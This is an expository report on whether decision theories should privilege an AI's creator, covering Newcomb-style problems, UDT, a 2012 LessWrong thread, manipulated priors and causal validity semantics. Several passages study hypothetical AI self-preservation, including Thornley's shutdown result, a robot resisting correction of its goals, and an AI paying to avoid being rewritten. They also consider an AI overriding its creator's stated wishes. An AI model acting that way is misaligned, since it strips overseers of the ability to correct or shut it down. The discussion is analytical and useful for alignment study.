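# Whether a decision theory should give special weight to the preferences of an agent's creator

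## What a decision theory contains and where the creator comes in

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. Most decision theorists take an agent's beliefs and wants as given and work out which option serves those wants best. An artificial agent also raises the question of where its beliefs and wants came from, because a creator put them there. In this report, a creator is whoever or whatever designs an agent and fixes its goals, its starting beliefs and its rule for choosing.

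In February 2012 Will Newsome, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, used the phrase "creatorless decision theory" for a theory that gives the preferences of an agent's creator no special place in the agent's decisions. The idea can sound obvious if it seems irrelevant who built the agent, or nonsensical if the agent seems to have no other preferences to act on. How it sounds depends mostly on what "a special place" means, and that depends on what the parts of a decision theory are.

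### Options, prior, utility function, rule

The *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), which the pseudonymous crazy88 helped to write, has a small case with all the parts in it. You can take a million dollars for sure, or accept an even chance of three million or nothing. Those are the options. The prior is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns before it has observed anything, here a half for winning and a half for losing. The utility function puts a number on each outcome to represent how strongly the agent prefers it. For somebody with no money, nothing might score 0, one million 1,000 and three million only 1,500, since the first million changes a life far more than the next two. The rule of choice is to take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities:

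EU(a) = Σ P(s if a) × U(a, s)

Here *a* is an option, *s* is a way the world might be, and P(s if a) is the probability of *s* if the agent chooses *a*. The sure million scores 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 and the gamble scores ½ × 1,500 + ½ × 0 = 750, so this agent takes the million, although the gamble is worth more in dollars on average. If only the score for three million changed, to 3,000, as it would for an agent who values every dollar equally, the gamble would score 1,500 and the agent would choose it, using the same beliefs and the same rule.

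The builder of an artificial agent specifies its utility function, its prior and its decision rule. The agent's options depend more on its circumstances, though the builder can limit them too, for example by building a robot without arms.

### Evidential, causal and updateless decision theory

Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret the term P(s if a), and Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969, makes the disagreement clear. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either a million dollars or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that the agent would take that box alone.

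| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential decision theorist reads P(s if a) as an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of *s* given the news that I do *a*. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and utility is measured in dollars, taking one box has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both has 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected utility as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

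A causal decision theorist counts only what an act causes. In Newcomb's problem, nothing the agent does now can change whether the million is in the box. If *q* is the probability that it is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth 1,000 more, whatever *q* is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, good decisions on this view aim at good outcomes rather than evidence of good outcomes. The view is most persuasive in medical cases. If some condition causes both a taste for a certain behaviour and a disease, giving up the behaviour provides evidence of better health but does not improve it. Opponents object that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists grant this, but reply that Newcomb's problem is an odd case in which the predictor rewards irrationality.

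Updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates policies instead of single acts, where a policy is a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation. The agent should choose the policy that is best by its prior and keep following it, even after observations that mean doing so will leave it worse off. LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, illustrates this with a threat in which Alice tells Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. To use invented numbers, suppose Alice loses 10 from a theft and another 50 if she takes revenge. If she would forgive a theft, Bob steals with probability 0.9 and her expected loss is 9. If she always takes revenge, he steals with probability 0.02 and her expected loss is 0.02 × 60 = 1.2, so this is the better policy before Bob acts. Once Bob has stolen something, a causal decision theorist in Alice's place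 would let the matter drop to avoid losing another 50, while an updateless agent would still take revenge.

The theory goes back to Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong. Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. It has its own source code S and a string X that contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must return some output Y. What would follow, Dai asks, if S returned Y on input X rather than some other output Z? One consequence is that every program that runs S on X gets Y as well, and if the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by running a copy of S, the predictor's copy gives the same answer as the agent. Dai treats the world itself as a program that calls S somewhere inside it. Since the agent may be unsure which program its world is, S carries a list of candidates P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and a utility function over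 their execution histories E₁, E₂, E₃ (complete records of how each one runs). The algorithm then returns the output Y* for which this sum is largest:

Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩) × U(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩)

P_Y is the probability that the programs would run in just that way if S returned Y. Dai uses a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate it and admits that nobody knows how to build one.

The agent never revises its probabilities in light of X in this procedure, which is why the theory is called "updateless", but it can still respond to evidence. In an example of Dai's, the algorithm draws balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white ones, and states before each draw how likely red is. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red balls among those still in the urn, which is the same answer an ordinary updating agent would give. The two kinds of agent act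 differently when what an agent would do after one observation affects how things go after a different one, usually because somebody has predicted or copied the agent.

Dai later repaired a fault in this version. He had assumed, as he explains in a passage that *UDT1.01*, a later series of posts on the theory, reprints, that if each output was the best one the whole strategy would be too. A coin toss shows how that can fail. The agent sees the result and picks $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the other side of the coin would have picked differently. An agent that expects its counterpart to take $10 will take $10 too. The repaired version, UDT1.1, rules this out, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets it down compactly. Let *f* be a function from inputs to outputs and M(f, E) the probability of the histories E if the agent implements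 *f*. Before it looks at any input, the agent finds the *f* with the highest

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

and afterwards it just looks up what that *f* prescribes for the input it got. In the coin case it takes $20 on both sides. McAllister begins with a list of what "one must specify" to have such an algorithm at all, and the utility function and the mathematical intuition are both on it. Somebody has to do the specifying.

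### What special weight could mean

Suppose Ada, a pharmacist, spends her savings on a robot that hands out medicine during an outbreak. The robot might give her special weight in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse.

The simplest way Ada comes in is as the source of the robot's goals. She wants as many people cured as possible, she writes that into the utility function, and the robot acts on it. In Dai's design, the builder similarly translates preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs and codes them into the AI. He calls translating them faithfully "a second major open problem". A commenter on his post pointed out that people use their preferences all the time but cannot state them in full, so a programmer cannot give a computer the full statement it could work with.

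Ada may also supply the standpoint, which is the information the robot uses to compare policies. A robot that follows UDT judges its policies by its prior, and its prior is whatever she gave it. What the robot later observes can then seem not to matter. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that under a close relative of UDT, even an agent that can see the million in the box must treat what it sees as irrelevant and reason instead about what the box would contain if the theory recommended taking both.

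In the discussion under his post, Dai went further and tried out the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". A creator with unlimited time and computing power could write a table of the best output for every possible input. The agent works out what that table would contain for the input it has received, and returns that. Dai came to the rule through a game in which two people each design an AI, and the AIs meet once in a prisoner's dilemma without being able to read each other's code. Each AI does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each designer gets their AI's score. "The human players are the real players in this game", Dai wrote, and he expected them to want defection. He conjectured that under this rule a creator who reasons causally would get an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem but still defects against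 a stranger. Such a creator sees that the code will affect a predictor who examines it later, but sees no way for it to affect an opponent who never will. The rule therefore gives the agent Ada's way of making decisions as well as her goals and information. Another commenter objected to this last part, saying that a human creator runs "BRAINS, not a decision theory" and asking why the accidents of a brain should settle what a good design is. Dai answered that the creator might itself be an AI, and that he was exploring the idea, not recommending it.

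A third possibility is that the robot owes Ada a debt. She spent her savings to build it, and it would not exist if she hadn't, so perhaps it has a reason to pay her back. That reason would not come from its goals. A robot that cares only about cures and reasons causally gains nothing by sending Ada money once it is running, unless the money leads to more cures. It is harder to say whether an updateless robot has a reason to pay. If Ada built it only because she foresaw that it would pay, her forecast plays much the same role as the predictor's guess in Newcomb's problem.

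Then there is partiality, where Ada's interests count for more than other people's. If the utility function adds up what happens to everyone,

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

with *u* for how well each person fares and *w* for how much that person counts, partiality towards Ada means that her *w* is larger than the rest. Say one dose is left, and it would do Ada 6 units of good and a stranger 10. With equal weights the stranger gets it. If Ada counts double, her 6 becomes 12 and she does.

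These can occur separately. Ada can program the robot to weigh everyone's preferences equally, and if she is the person she appears to be, she will. The robot then gets all its goals from her but still makes her wait her turn. If it reasons causally, it also gives her old forecasts no weight once it has seen where the sick people are. Families show that debt can exist without the rest. A grown son may support his parents in old age because they raised him, even if his ambitions would baffle them and they never shared his opinions. He may also rescue his mother from the water before a stranger simply because she is his mother, which is partiality with no thought of repayment. So denying that creators deserve special weight is unclear until we know which kind of weight is meant. Denying partiality is ordinary impartial ethics, while denying that the creator's goals are the agent's goals is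 much stranger.

### Why the orthogonality thesis makes the denial puzzling

The strangeness comes from the orthogonality thesis, a widely held view about minds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The usual example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It might be extremely good at physics and persuasion, and it would use both to make paperclips. The expected-utility formula shows why many people find the thesis natural. Intelligence affects how good the agent's probabilities are and how well it searches its options, but the utility function is a separate part of the formula that this skill doesn't supply. One commenter on Dai's post compared a powerful reasoner without the right goal to engineering software that very capably solves the wrong problem because it is working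 from a random building plan.

If that is right, an agent with no goals cannot reason its way to good ones. Without the goals its creator gave it, the agent has nothing to maximise, or its goals come from a less promising source, such as a coding error. Giving the creator no special weight then looks like advice to build an agent that does nothing or does something nobody chose.

That conclusion is too quick, because the denial need not be about where the goals come from. Someone can fully accept the orthogonality thesis and still reject the creator's standpoint, the debt and the partiality. The thesis is about which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible, so it doesn't settle how agents with different goals will behave when they have to take each other into account. Two such agents may still find it worthwhile to act on a compromise. Someone who also denies that the source of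 the goals matters would have to reject the thesis or show that the compromise removes the effect of different starting points.

In the same discussion, a commenter challenged the neat separation of goals from everything else, arguing that a builder who gets the rule of choice wrong damages the goals as well. A causal agent that can rewrite its own code will foresee trouble with predictors and replace itself with something better. Its successor may still keep some flaw, such as a readiness to settle for $1,000 in Newcomb problems set up before the rewrite. One can call that a mistake or a peculiar preference that the agent satisfies perfectly. The reply was that the second description uses "preference" so loosely that the word would apply to ripples on a pond. That seems right about the word, but a creator who supplies excellent goals with a poor rule of choice still may not get an agent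 that pursues those goals.

### Choosing rationally and building an agent

Whether an agent has reason to favour its creator is a separate question from whether a creator should build an agent that does. The second question belongs to what Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls "constructive decision theory", which concerns how we want artificial agents to behave and how we can build agents that behave that way. Thornley sets it beside the two traditional branches, descriptive decision theory, which concerns how actual agents behave, and normative decision theory, which concerns how rational agents behave.

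Thornley's main example is an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Such an agent is hard to design. Thornley proves that, under conditions that look harmless, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to keep people from pressing it. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run of activity. Agents that lack preferences in this way can be exploited by a known trick, a series of trades that leaves them paying for something they could have had for free. They can protect themselves by making a plan and sticking to it, though some philosophers consider this irrational. Thornley answers that it matters little to the builder whether those philosophers are right, so long as an agent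 can stick to a plan and we can train it to.

Newcomb's problem shows the same split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a causal decision theorist can consistently hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take one box when the time comes. This is awkward for a person to believe about themselves, but it is no trouble for a builder, because a builder chooses the disposition. A causal theorist who programs a robot today, knowing that a predictor will examine it tomorrow, programs it to take one box.

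The creator has a role in the design question that they don't have in the other question, because the creator is the one asking it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that decision theory is necessary for aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests, so they already assume that a good design serves human interests. Ada has to compare possible robots by her own standards, even if she wants a robot that treats her like anybody else. That doesn't show that a finished robot that came to disregard her wishes would be reasoning badly. But even if someone proved that it would be reasoning well, Ada would still have good reason not to build it.

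## The 2012 proposal and what its author meant

The phrase "creatorless decision theory" comes from a conversation about superstition in *Rationality Quotes February 2012* (2012), one of LessWrong's monthly threads for sharing quotations. Newsome and a regular commenter called wedrifid were discussing why some superstitions bring good luck, which Newsome attributed partly to the gods. Wedrifid replied that if gods exist, acting as though they do is no more superstitious than acting as though quarks do.

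They disagreed about more than a word. In wedrifid's view, UDT shaped most of Newsome's thinking about what to believe, and this led him to drastic conclusions about morality and gods. Newsome partly agreed. He said he believed in gods with a small g because of evidence, but in an objective morality largely because of his intuitions about decision theory. He equated this morality with the God of Plato and Thomas Aquinas, with an objectively optimal decision theory, and with Chaitin's omega, a number from the theory of computation.

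When a reader asked what omega had to do with morality, Newsome replied that objective morality is the objectively optimal policy, though "justified" may be a better word than "optimal". He argued that a policy that used every digit of omega would be better justified than one that didn't. Such a policy could serve as a standard for judging imperfect approximations such as human minds, in which he thought beliefs and preferences are ambiguously mixed.

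Someone objected that decisions are optimal only for a particular utility function, so an agent with a different one might do best to make paperclips. Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI safety researcher, guessed that Newsome meant that wise agents would all bargain their way to one common goal. Newsome told a commenter to read more decision theory. He said he was mildly surprised that the commenter was still lost after reading an earlier thread that, in his words, "hints at the intuitions behind a creatorless decision theory". He added that the idea wasn't very complicated, though it might look like a hidden agenda for value deathism, Vladimir Nesov's name for treating the loss of present values as acceptable because it is hard to prevent.

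The aside contains no definition. For something more technical, Newsome recommended a note by Nesov on how an agent might split into coordinated parts when it observes something. In Nesov's construction, an updateless agent that sees a coin land heads concentrates on working out what follows from heads, and leaves the tails world to the version of itself that saw tails. It gains computing power for its own problem but coordinates less well with its counterpart. Someone in the thread, evidently Nesov himself, replied that the agent's preference stays the same throughout, and that he didn't know how the note related to what Newsome was discussing. The connection is hard to see, because a theory that demotes the creator's goals ought to change the goals or how the agent uses them, and the note changes neither.

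Newsome answered that he felt guilty giving no information when he could give a little, and wrote a string of half-sentences joined by the word "bla". In them he mentioned omega again, along with the principle of sufficient reason (the doctrine that everything has an explanation) and "causal validity", an idea from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001). Somebody pointed out that he could have been much clearer in the same number of words.

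### What Newsome left unsaid

"Creatorless" is most naturally read as meaning that the creator's preferences have no special status, but Newsome didn't say this explicitly. He didn't say what prior or utility function the agent would have, how it would choose in Newcomb's problem or any other case, or whether the creator was a programmer, humanity, evolution or God. He also didn't say whether he was rejecting the creator as the source of the agent's goals, as the standpoint for judging policies, as someone to repay, or as someone whose interests count for more.

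His other comments on LessWrong clarify his meaning a little. He disliked the term "Friendly AI" because it implies friendliness to humans, which he considered a value judgment, and he suggested "Justified Artificial Intelligence" as an alternative. So he seems to have wanted to hold an AI to a standard that didn't come from the people who built it. That is much more about where the goals come from than about debt or partiality.

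Newsome was most specific about pre-rationality, an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. A pre-rational agent reasons as if it had existed before it had a prior, and treats learning which prior it would get as one more piece of information about the world. Wei Dai asked whether the same should apply to utility functions. This seemed absurd to him, because agents who differ only by accidents of their making would all have to want the same things, but he asked whether anyone was tempted to accept it anyway. Newsome said that accepting it was very close to his own position. On this view, Ada's robot would treat "I want people cured" as a fact about the workshop it came from, and ask what it should want given that fact.

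It is hard to know how the robot would answer. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* argues that even for beliefs, Hanson's condition gives a robot no guidance on how to become pre-rational if it isn't already. The problem is worse for goals, because a robot that sets aside its prior can still observe the world, but if it sets aside its goals too, it has no way to rank what it observes.

Newsome might have said that this takes the formula too literally. In the February thread, Christiano said that one could write down an agent that cares only about proving Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Newsome doubted that it would be an agent in the ordinary sense, any more than the planet Saturn is. He thought "beliefs" and "preferences" were convenient labels that might not match anything in the world reliably enough to support conclusions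 about real minds. If so, a mind may have no separate place for its creator to put the goals, and the orthogonality thesis loses the neat division that made it look natural. Christiano replied by asking whether the program would print a proof if we ran it. Doubts about labels don't settle that factual question, and if the answer is yes, the program pursues the goal its author gave it, whatever labels we use.

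Others on the forum tried to get a fuller account from him. Kaj Sotala, another regular, complained that Newsome made himself immune to criticism by not explaining his theories clearly. Newsome replied that he claimed to have skills, and asked whether he had ever claimed to have theories. Sotala answered that nobody understood Newsome's claims well enough to criticise them. Dai advised him to work out the details of his objective morality before tying it to God. Newsome had been planning a long explanation, but he proposed to write it in Latin so that only people who already respected his opinions would bother to read it.

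### Chaitin's omega

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined omega in the 1970s. Take a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, and write a program by tossing a coin for each bit. Omega is the probability that the program you get will eventually stop rather than run forever:

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum runs over every program *p* that stops, and |p| is its length in bits. Anyone who knew the first *n* binary digits of omega could find out which programs of up to *n* bits ever stop. They would run all programs side by side, add 2^(−|p|) to a total whenever one stops, and wait until the total reaches the number given by the known digits. Any program of *n* bits or fewer that is still running by then will run forever, because stopping would push the total above omega.

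That would be worth knowing, since many unsolved problems in mathematics could be settled by knowing whether a particular program stops. For example, a program that searches for an even number that breaks Goldbach's conjecture stops only if the conjecture is false. But no computer program can keep producing the digits correctly forever, so no machine we could build could follow a policy that uses all of them.

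Omega settles questions of fact, but the objection to Newsome was about goals. If we gave omega's digits to Ada's robot and to an agent that makes paperclips, each would get better at what it was already doing. Christiano thought that omega concealed some ordinary intuitions about computation and approximation, and that it was misleading because it was superfluous, not because it was incoherent. A kinder reading is that Newsome wanted an example of a standard that is perfectly definite even though nobody can reach it. He said elsewhere that he found the mere existence of omega useful in arguments about how to form beliefs, though he granted that we know hardly any of its digits and that its value depends on the programming language. Omega does show that a standard can exist out of reach, but this gives no reason to think that there is one for goals.

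### The argument from a manipulated prior

A reply to Christiano, evidently by Newsome, contains the only argument in the thread that can be made precise. Suppose agent X can set agent Y's prior but can't change Y's preferences. X can then give Y a perverse prior that makes Y serve X's preferences while sincerely pursuing its own.

Say Ada's robot has to send its medicine either to the harbour or to the hills. It doesn't know where the outbreak is, and the two places are in fact equally likely. Choosing correctly would cure 10 people at the harbour or 20 in the hills, and choosing wrongly would cure nobody. Ada wrote its goals, but she bought its forecasting software from Boris, who owns the harbour warehouse and charges by the crate.

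| | Outbreak at harbour (A) | Outbreak in hills (B) | Expected cures, prior ½ for A | Expected cures, prior 0.8 for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send to harbour (act 1) | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Send to hills (act 2) | 0 | 20 | 10 | 4 |

With the true prior, the robot goes to the hills, where the expected value is 10, compared with 5 at the harbour. If Boris sets the probability of a harbour outbreak at 0.8, the robot goes to the harbour, by 8 to 4. Any probability above two thirds would have been enough. Boris hasn't changed how much the robot values a cure, but it chooses exactly as it would if it had the true prior and scored success at the harbour as 16 and success in the hills as 8, since ½ × 16 = 8 and ½ × 8 = 4.

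This works for any pair of priors that rule out the same states. If P is the true prior and Q the false one, multiply each utility by Q(s)/P(s):

Σ Q(s) × U(a, s) = Σ P(s) × [Q(s)/P(s)] × U(a, s)

Here the multipliers are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the harbour and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the hills, so 10 becomes 16 and 20 becomes 8.

Boris cannot choose a prior over these two states that makes the robot tip the medicine into the sea, because that cures nobody in either state, and at least one of the other options always has some chance of curing somebody. He would have to get the robot to assign enough probability to a third state in which medicine in the sea cures people. Evidence can also override the prior he chooses. If a report that is right nine times in ten places the outbreak in the hills, the robot's probability for the harbour falls from 0.8 to about 0.31, and the hills have the higher expected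 value, 13.8 to 3.1. With a prior of 0.99, the robot would still choose the harbour after one such report, but not after two independent ones.

Economists and statisticians call the same difficulty state-dependent utility. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to work out a person's probabilities from their choices among bets, but he had to assume that a prize is worth the same to them whatever happens. Robert Aumann raised the problem in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. To use invented numbers, suppose the man thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving, and $100 is worth 10 to him if she lives and 2 if she dies. A bet that pays $100 if she lives is worth ½ × 10 = 5 to him, and one that pays $100 if she dies is worth ½ × 2 = 1. An onlooker who assumed that $100 was worth the same to him either way would conclude that he thinks she has a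 five in six chance of surviving.

Choices determine only the product of probability and utility, up to the zero and unit of the scale. Watching the robot for longer doesn't separate the two. A robot with a prior of ½ and utilities of 16 and 8 would also turn to the hills after the same report, by 7.2 to 1.6, because new evidence multiplies both robots' products by the same factors. One would have to ask the robot what it believes, or look inside it. Hanson separated them by convention, putting whatever concerns the world into the probabilities and whatever concerns the agent into the utilities. Dai suspected that the line between the objective and subjective parts of preference belongs somewhere else, though he called this a vague idea. Newsome shared the suspicion, saying that he used most of the same intuitions for values as for probabilities, and that both seemed to be special cases of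 something more fundamental, since one can divide up a policy in more than one way.

That shows that a creator can get what it wants without writing the agent's goals. Someone who wanted a creatorless agent could remove Ada's preferences from the utility function but keep a prior that she or Boris had chosen, and this might leave most of the creator's influence in place.

Newsome went further, writing that the argument run in reverse gives "a notion of an objectively false preference". He presumably had in mind something like a robot with the true prior and utilities of 16 and 8, which behaves just like a robot with a false prior and utilities of 10 and 20. The second robot's prior is mistaken, so perhaps the first robot's preferences are too.

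But the first robot also behaves just like one that scores the two successes at 4 and 40 and has a prior of 20/21 for the harbour, and like countless others. We can match its choices to almost any preferences by inventing a suitably wrong prior. To call 16 and 8 false, we must also assume that some particular utilities are the robot's true ones, whatever it chooses. In Boris's case we know which those are, because Ada wrote down 10 and 20 before he arrived. The argument therefore takes its standard of true preferences from the creator. A theory that doesn't refer to a creator would need another standard, and Newsome proposed objective morality, which is what he wanted false preferences to help explain.

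Preferences can be false in a more modest way. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where the Dexters and the Sinisters fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents but disagree about which side causes fewer. If driving on the left is safer, the Dexters' preference rests on a mistake, which they could discover by counting crashes. Calling a preference false in this way doesn't require objective morality, but it does require a deeper goal to judge the preference by, so it doesn't help when people disagree about whether accidents are bad.

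### Goals as the output of a process that can go wrong

Newsome's mention of causal validity suggests that a goal could also be called false because of how the agent came to have it. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could recover from its programmers' mistakes, including mistakes about what it should want. Under what he calls causal validity semantics, the AI regards its goals, and the rest of its design, as the product of a chain of causes that runs from the programmers' reasons through their intentions and keystrokes to its code. An error may have entered at any point in that chain. In his example, an AI is typing the word "friendly" and a stray q appears after the r. Unless the AI has some reason to think that "frqendly" is better, it deletes the q. He treats bugs, bits flipped by radiation and errors in a programmer's thinking the same way.

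Suppose Ada wants the robot to value a child's recovery as much as an adult's, but types 0.1 instead of 1. A robot that takes its goals as final will make the children wait. It also has a reason to stop her from fixing the number, since the fix would make things worse by its present goals. A robot with causal validity semantics can recognize that the 0.1 was a typing mistake and correct it. It can also correct errors in her reasoning. If she put the harbour first because she wrongly believed that nobody lived in the hills, it can keep her aim of curing as many people as possible and drop the false belief.

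This lowers Ada's individual authority as creator, because what she types and what she thinks are both only evidence of what the goal should be. Yudkowsky also wanted the result not to depend on who the programmer was, so the finished AI was to base its philosophy on what human beings have in common and leave out the programmer's personal beliefs and attachments. He argued that if everybody's dispositions were combined, the selfish ones would mostly cancel out, because each favours somebody different, while the altruistic ones would add up. If Ada had a grudge against the hill people and wrote it into the goals, the robot would discard it as a mistake, like the stray q. If she insisted that she meant it, the robot would take that as further evidence about where the grudge came from, and could overrule her on her own behalf.

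Humanity as a whole keeps its authority, and the AI would find that authority hard to escape. Yudkowsky relies on a rule that "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes". Suppose the AI suspects that the humans were lying or deluded when they told it its purpose. They can't reassure it, because anything they say comes from the same suspect source. But the AI comes from that source too. If human thinking about goals is entirely worthless, then so are the standards by which the AI would judge the humans, and it has no better purpose to pursue. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI that lost all its goals in this way would shut down in an orderly fashion, because its programmers had prepared it to. He admitted that the causal link doesn't prove that an AI should serve human purposes, and that it wouldn't persuade an arbitrary intelligence. It only means that an AI that wants a morality from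 outside humanity has to explain where that morality comes from.

Newsome may have thought he could explain it. This is again a reconstruction, but it would account for why he listed causal validity next to the principle of sufficient reason, and why he spoke elsewhere of a "First and Final Cause of morality". If the robot should treat its goals as the output of a process that can go wrong, Ada should presumably treat hers the same way, since she got them from her upbringing and from evolution. A robot that is willing to consider Ada's reasons for what she typed might as well also consider what produced those reasons.

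Yudkowsky saw that the rule would invalidate every goal, including whatever made the rule worth applying, because far enough back there are no valid causes, only chemistry. He therefore proposed that the AI instead use its current principles, taken together, to judge each of its parts and its own history, much as human philosophers do. He called this conclusion "still very tentative".

Looking past Ada to the source of her own goals raises another difficulty. The stray q is a mistake because somebody meant to type "friendly", and 0.1 is a mistake because Ada meant 1. Evolution gave people their goals without any intention, so there is none for the robot to restore. A creator who intended something by those goals would solve the problem, which may be why Newsome's version included God, but the theory would then still depend on a creator.

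## Whether the moment of creation is the right standpoint

Tracing Ada's goals back to their source leads to chemistry or to God. It is easier to set aside some of her information, because anyone can imagine knowing less than she did. UDT already has the robot judge its policies as if it knew less than it does, so why should it stop at what Ada knew when she built it?

Newsome never set out an argument along these lines, but his sympathy for pre-rationality suggests one. Here is a reconstruction:

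1. An agent should follow the policy that was best before it made its observations.
2. To apply that rule, someone has to choose how early a standpoint to take. Whatever was known by then goes into the prior, and whatever comes later counts as an observation.
3. Nothing about the moment of creation makes it the right standpoint.
4. So the creator's standpoint has no privilege.

### Counterfactual mugging

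The usual test of the rule about observations comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor that never lies or makes mistakes tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and you will never meet the predictor again. Should you pay?

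Paying now gets you nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 unless you paid the $100, and then paying after tails would have been the cheaper option. Nesov rules this out by having you learn about the game only after the toss, so any reason to pay has to come from the way you make decisions.

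In the discussion that followed, a defender of paying argued that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays should pay when the time comes. A critic replied that the coin has already landed, so the even chance no longer exists. An agent following UDT would pay, as the defender recommends.

In a later variation on Nesov's case, posted on LessWrong, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then hands over $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other side. An agent that would pay on both sides gains $9,900, while one that considers only the side it has seen refuses and gains nothing. This is good evidence that an agent should sometimes take the other side into account, but it is weaker support for paying in the original case, where someone who pays after tails is $100 poorer.

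### A coin that landed before the robot existed

In Nesov's thought experiment, the agent already exists when the coin is tossed. To separate the agent's observations from its creator's, suppose instead that the predictor tosses the coin on Monday and Ada sees it land tails. She builds the robot on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the predictor asks it for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have worked out which robot Ada would have built after seeing tails. It would then have given the robot she built after seeing heads $10,000 if the tails robot would have paid the $100. The robot spends its money on medicine, and every dollar does the same amount of good.

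| Standpoint | Probability of tails | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Monday's toss | ½ | $4,950 | $0 |
| Ada's knowledge on Tuesday | 1 | −$100 | $0 |

Ada can give the robot either prior. If she writes down what she knows on Tuesday, the robot refuses to pay, but if she writes down the probabilities she had before the toss, it pays. Both robots follow UDT exactly and have the same goals, so deciding to build an updateless robot doesn't settle which one to build.

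Ada knows more on Tuesday than on Monday, and what she knows is true. That is the obvious reason to choose Tuesday as the standpoint, but it isn't enough for anyone who accepts UDT's answer to Nesov's original problem. An agent that has seen tails in that problem also knows something true, and under UDT it still pays.

A more interesting defence starts from *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that treats such choices as "cooperating with your past self". The robot had no past self on Monday, so if it owes cooperation only to earlier versions of itself, its obligations start on Tuesday. That would give the moment of creation a natural role.

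But the robot didn't commit itself to anything on Tuesday either. Ada chose its prior, much as upbringing and evolution shaped hers. If she is updateless herself, she'll follow the policy that was best before Monday's toss and build a robot that pays. The robot then judges from a standpoint earlier than its own creation because its creator wanted it to. So I think the claim that creation is nothing special can be defended against someone who accepts the updateless rule, while someone who rejects the rule has no reason to judge even from Tuesday's standpoint.

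### Successors built by causal decision theorists

A causal decision theorist has a reason to treat creation as special. Suppose Ada is a causal decision theorist, and the predictor plans a second toss for Thursday, after it has examined the finished robot. Her code will affect what the predictor finds, so she programs the robot to pay if Thursday's coin lands tails, a policy worth $4,950 on average. She also programs it to refuse to pay for Monday's coin, because nothing she writes on Tuesday can recover that money.

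Soares and Fallenstein describe the same pattern in an agent that can rewrite itself. The agent will soon be copied and play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, a causal agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, its preferences are the same but it leaves its code alone, because a rewrite would no longer affect the copy.

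*Son of CDT*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, is named after the successor that a causal decision theory (CDT) agent would build. For this successor, the moment when its parent wrote its code has "magical significance". In Newcomb's problem, the successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, but both if the predictor examined the parent and worked out what successor it would write. Any agents that the successor builds will treat the same moment as special. The successor takes one box only if the prediction depends causally on the new code, regardless of when the prediction is made. It would therefore take both boxes even if the predictor worked from an old copy of the parent a year later.

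Causal reasoning can be expensive for an AI in a case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if the AI seems sure to pay. The AI knows all this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides. It would do best to rewrite itself to refuse, since the researcher would foresee the rewrite from the original code and not release the virus. But a causal AI reasons that a rewrite now can't change a forecast based on the old code, so it stays ready to pay and the researcher blackmails it. If it is certain that the blackmail is coming, it would even spend $49 million to stop someone from rewriting it to refuse, because refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying.

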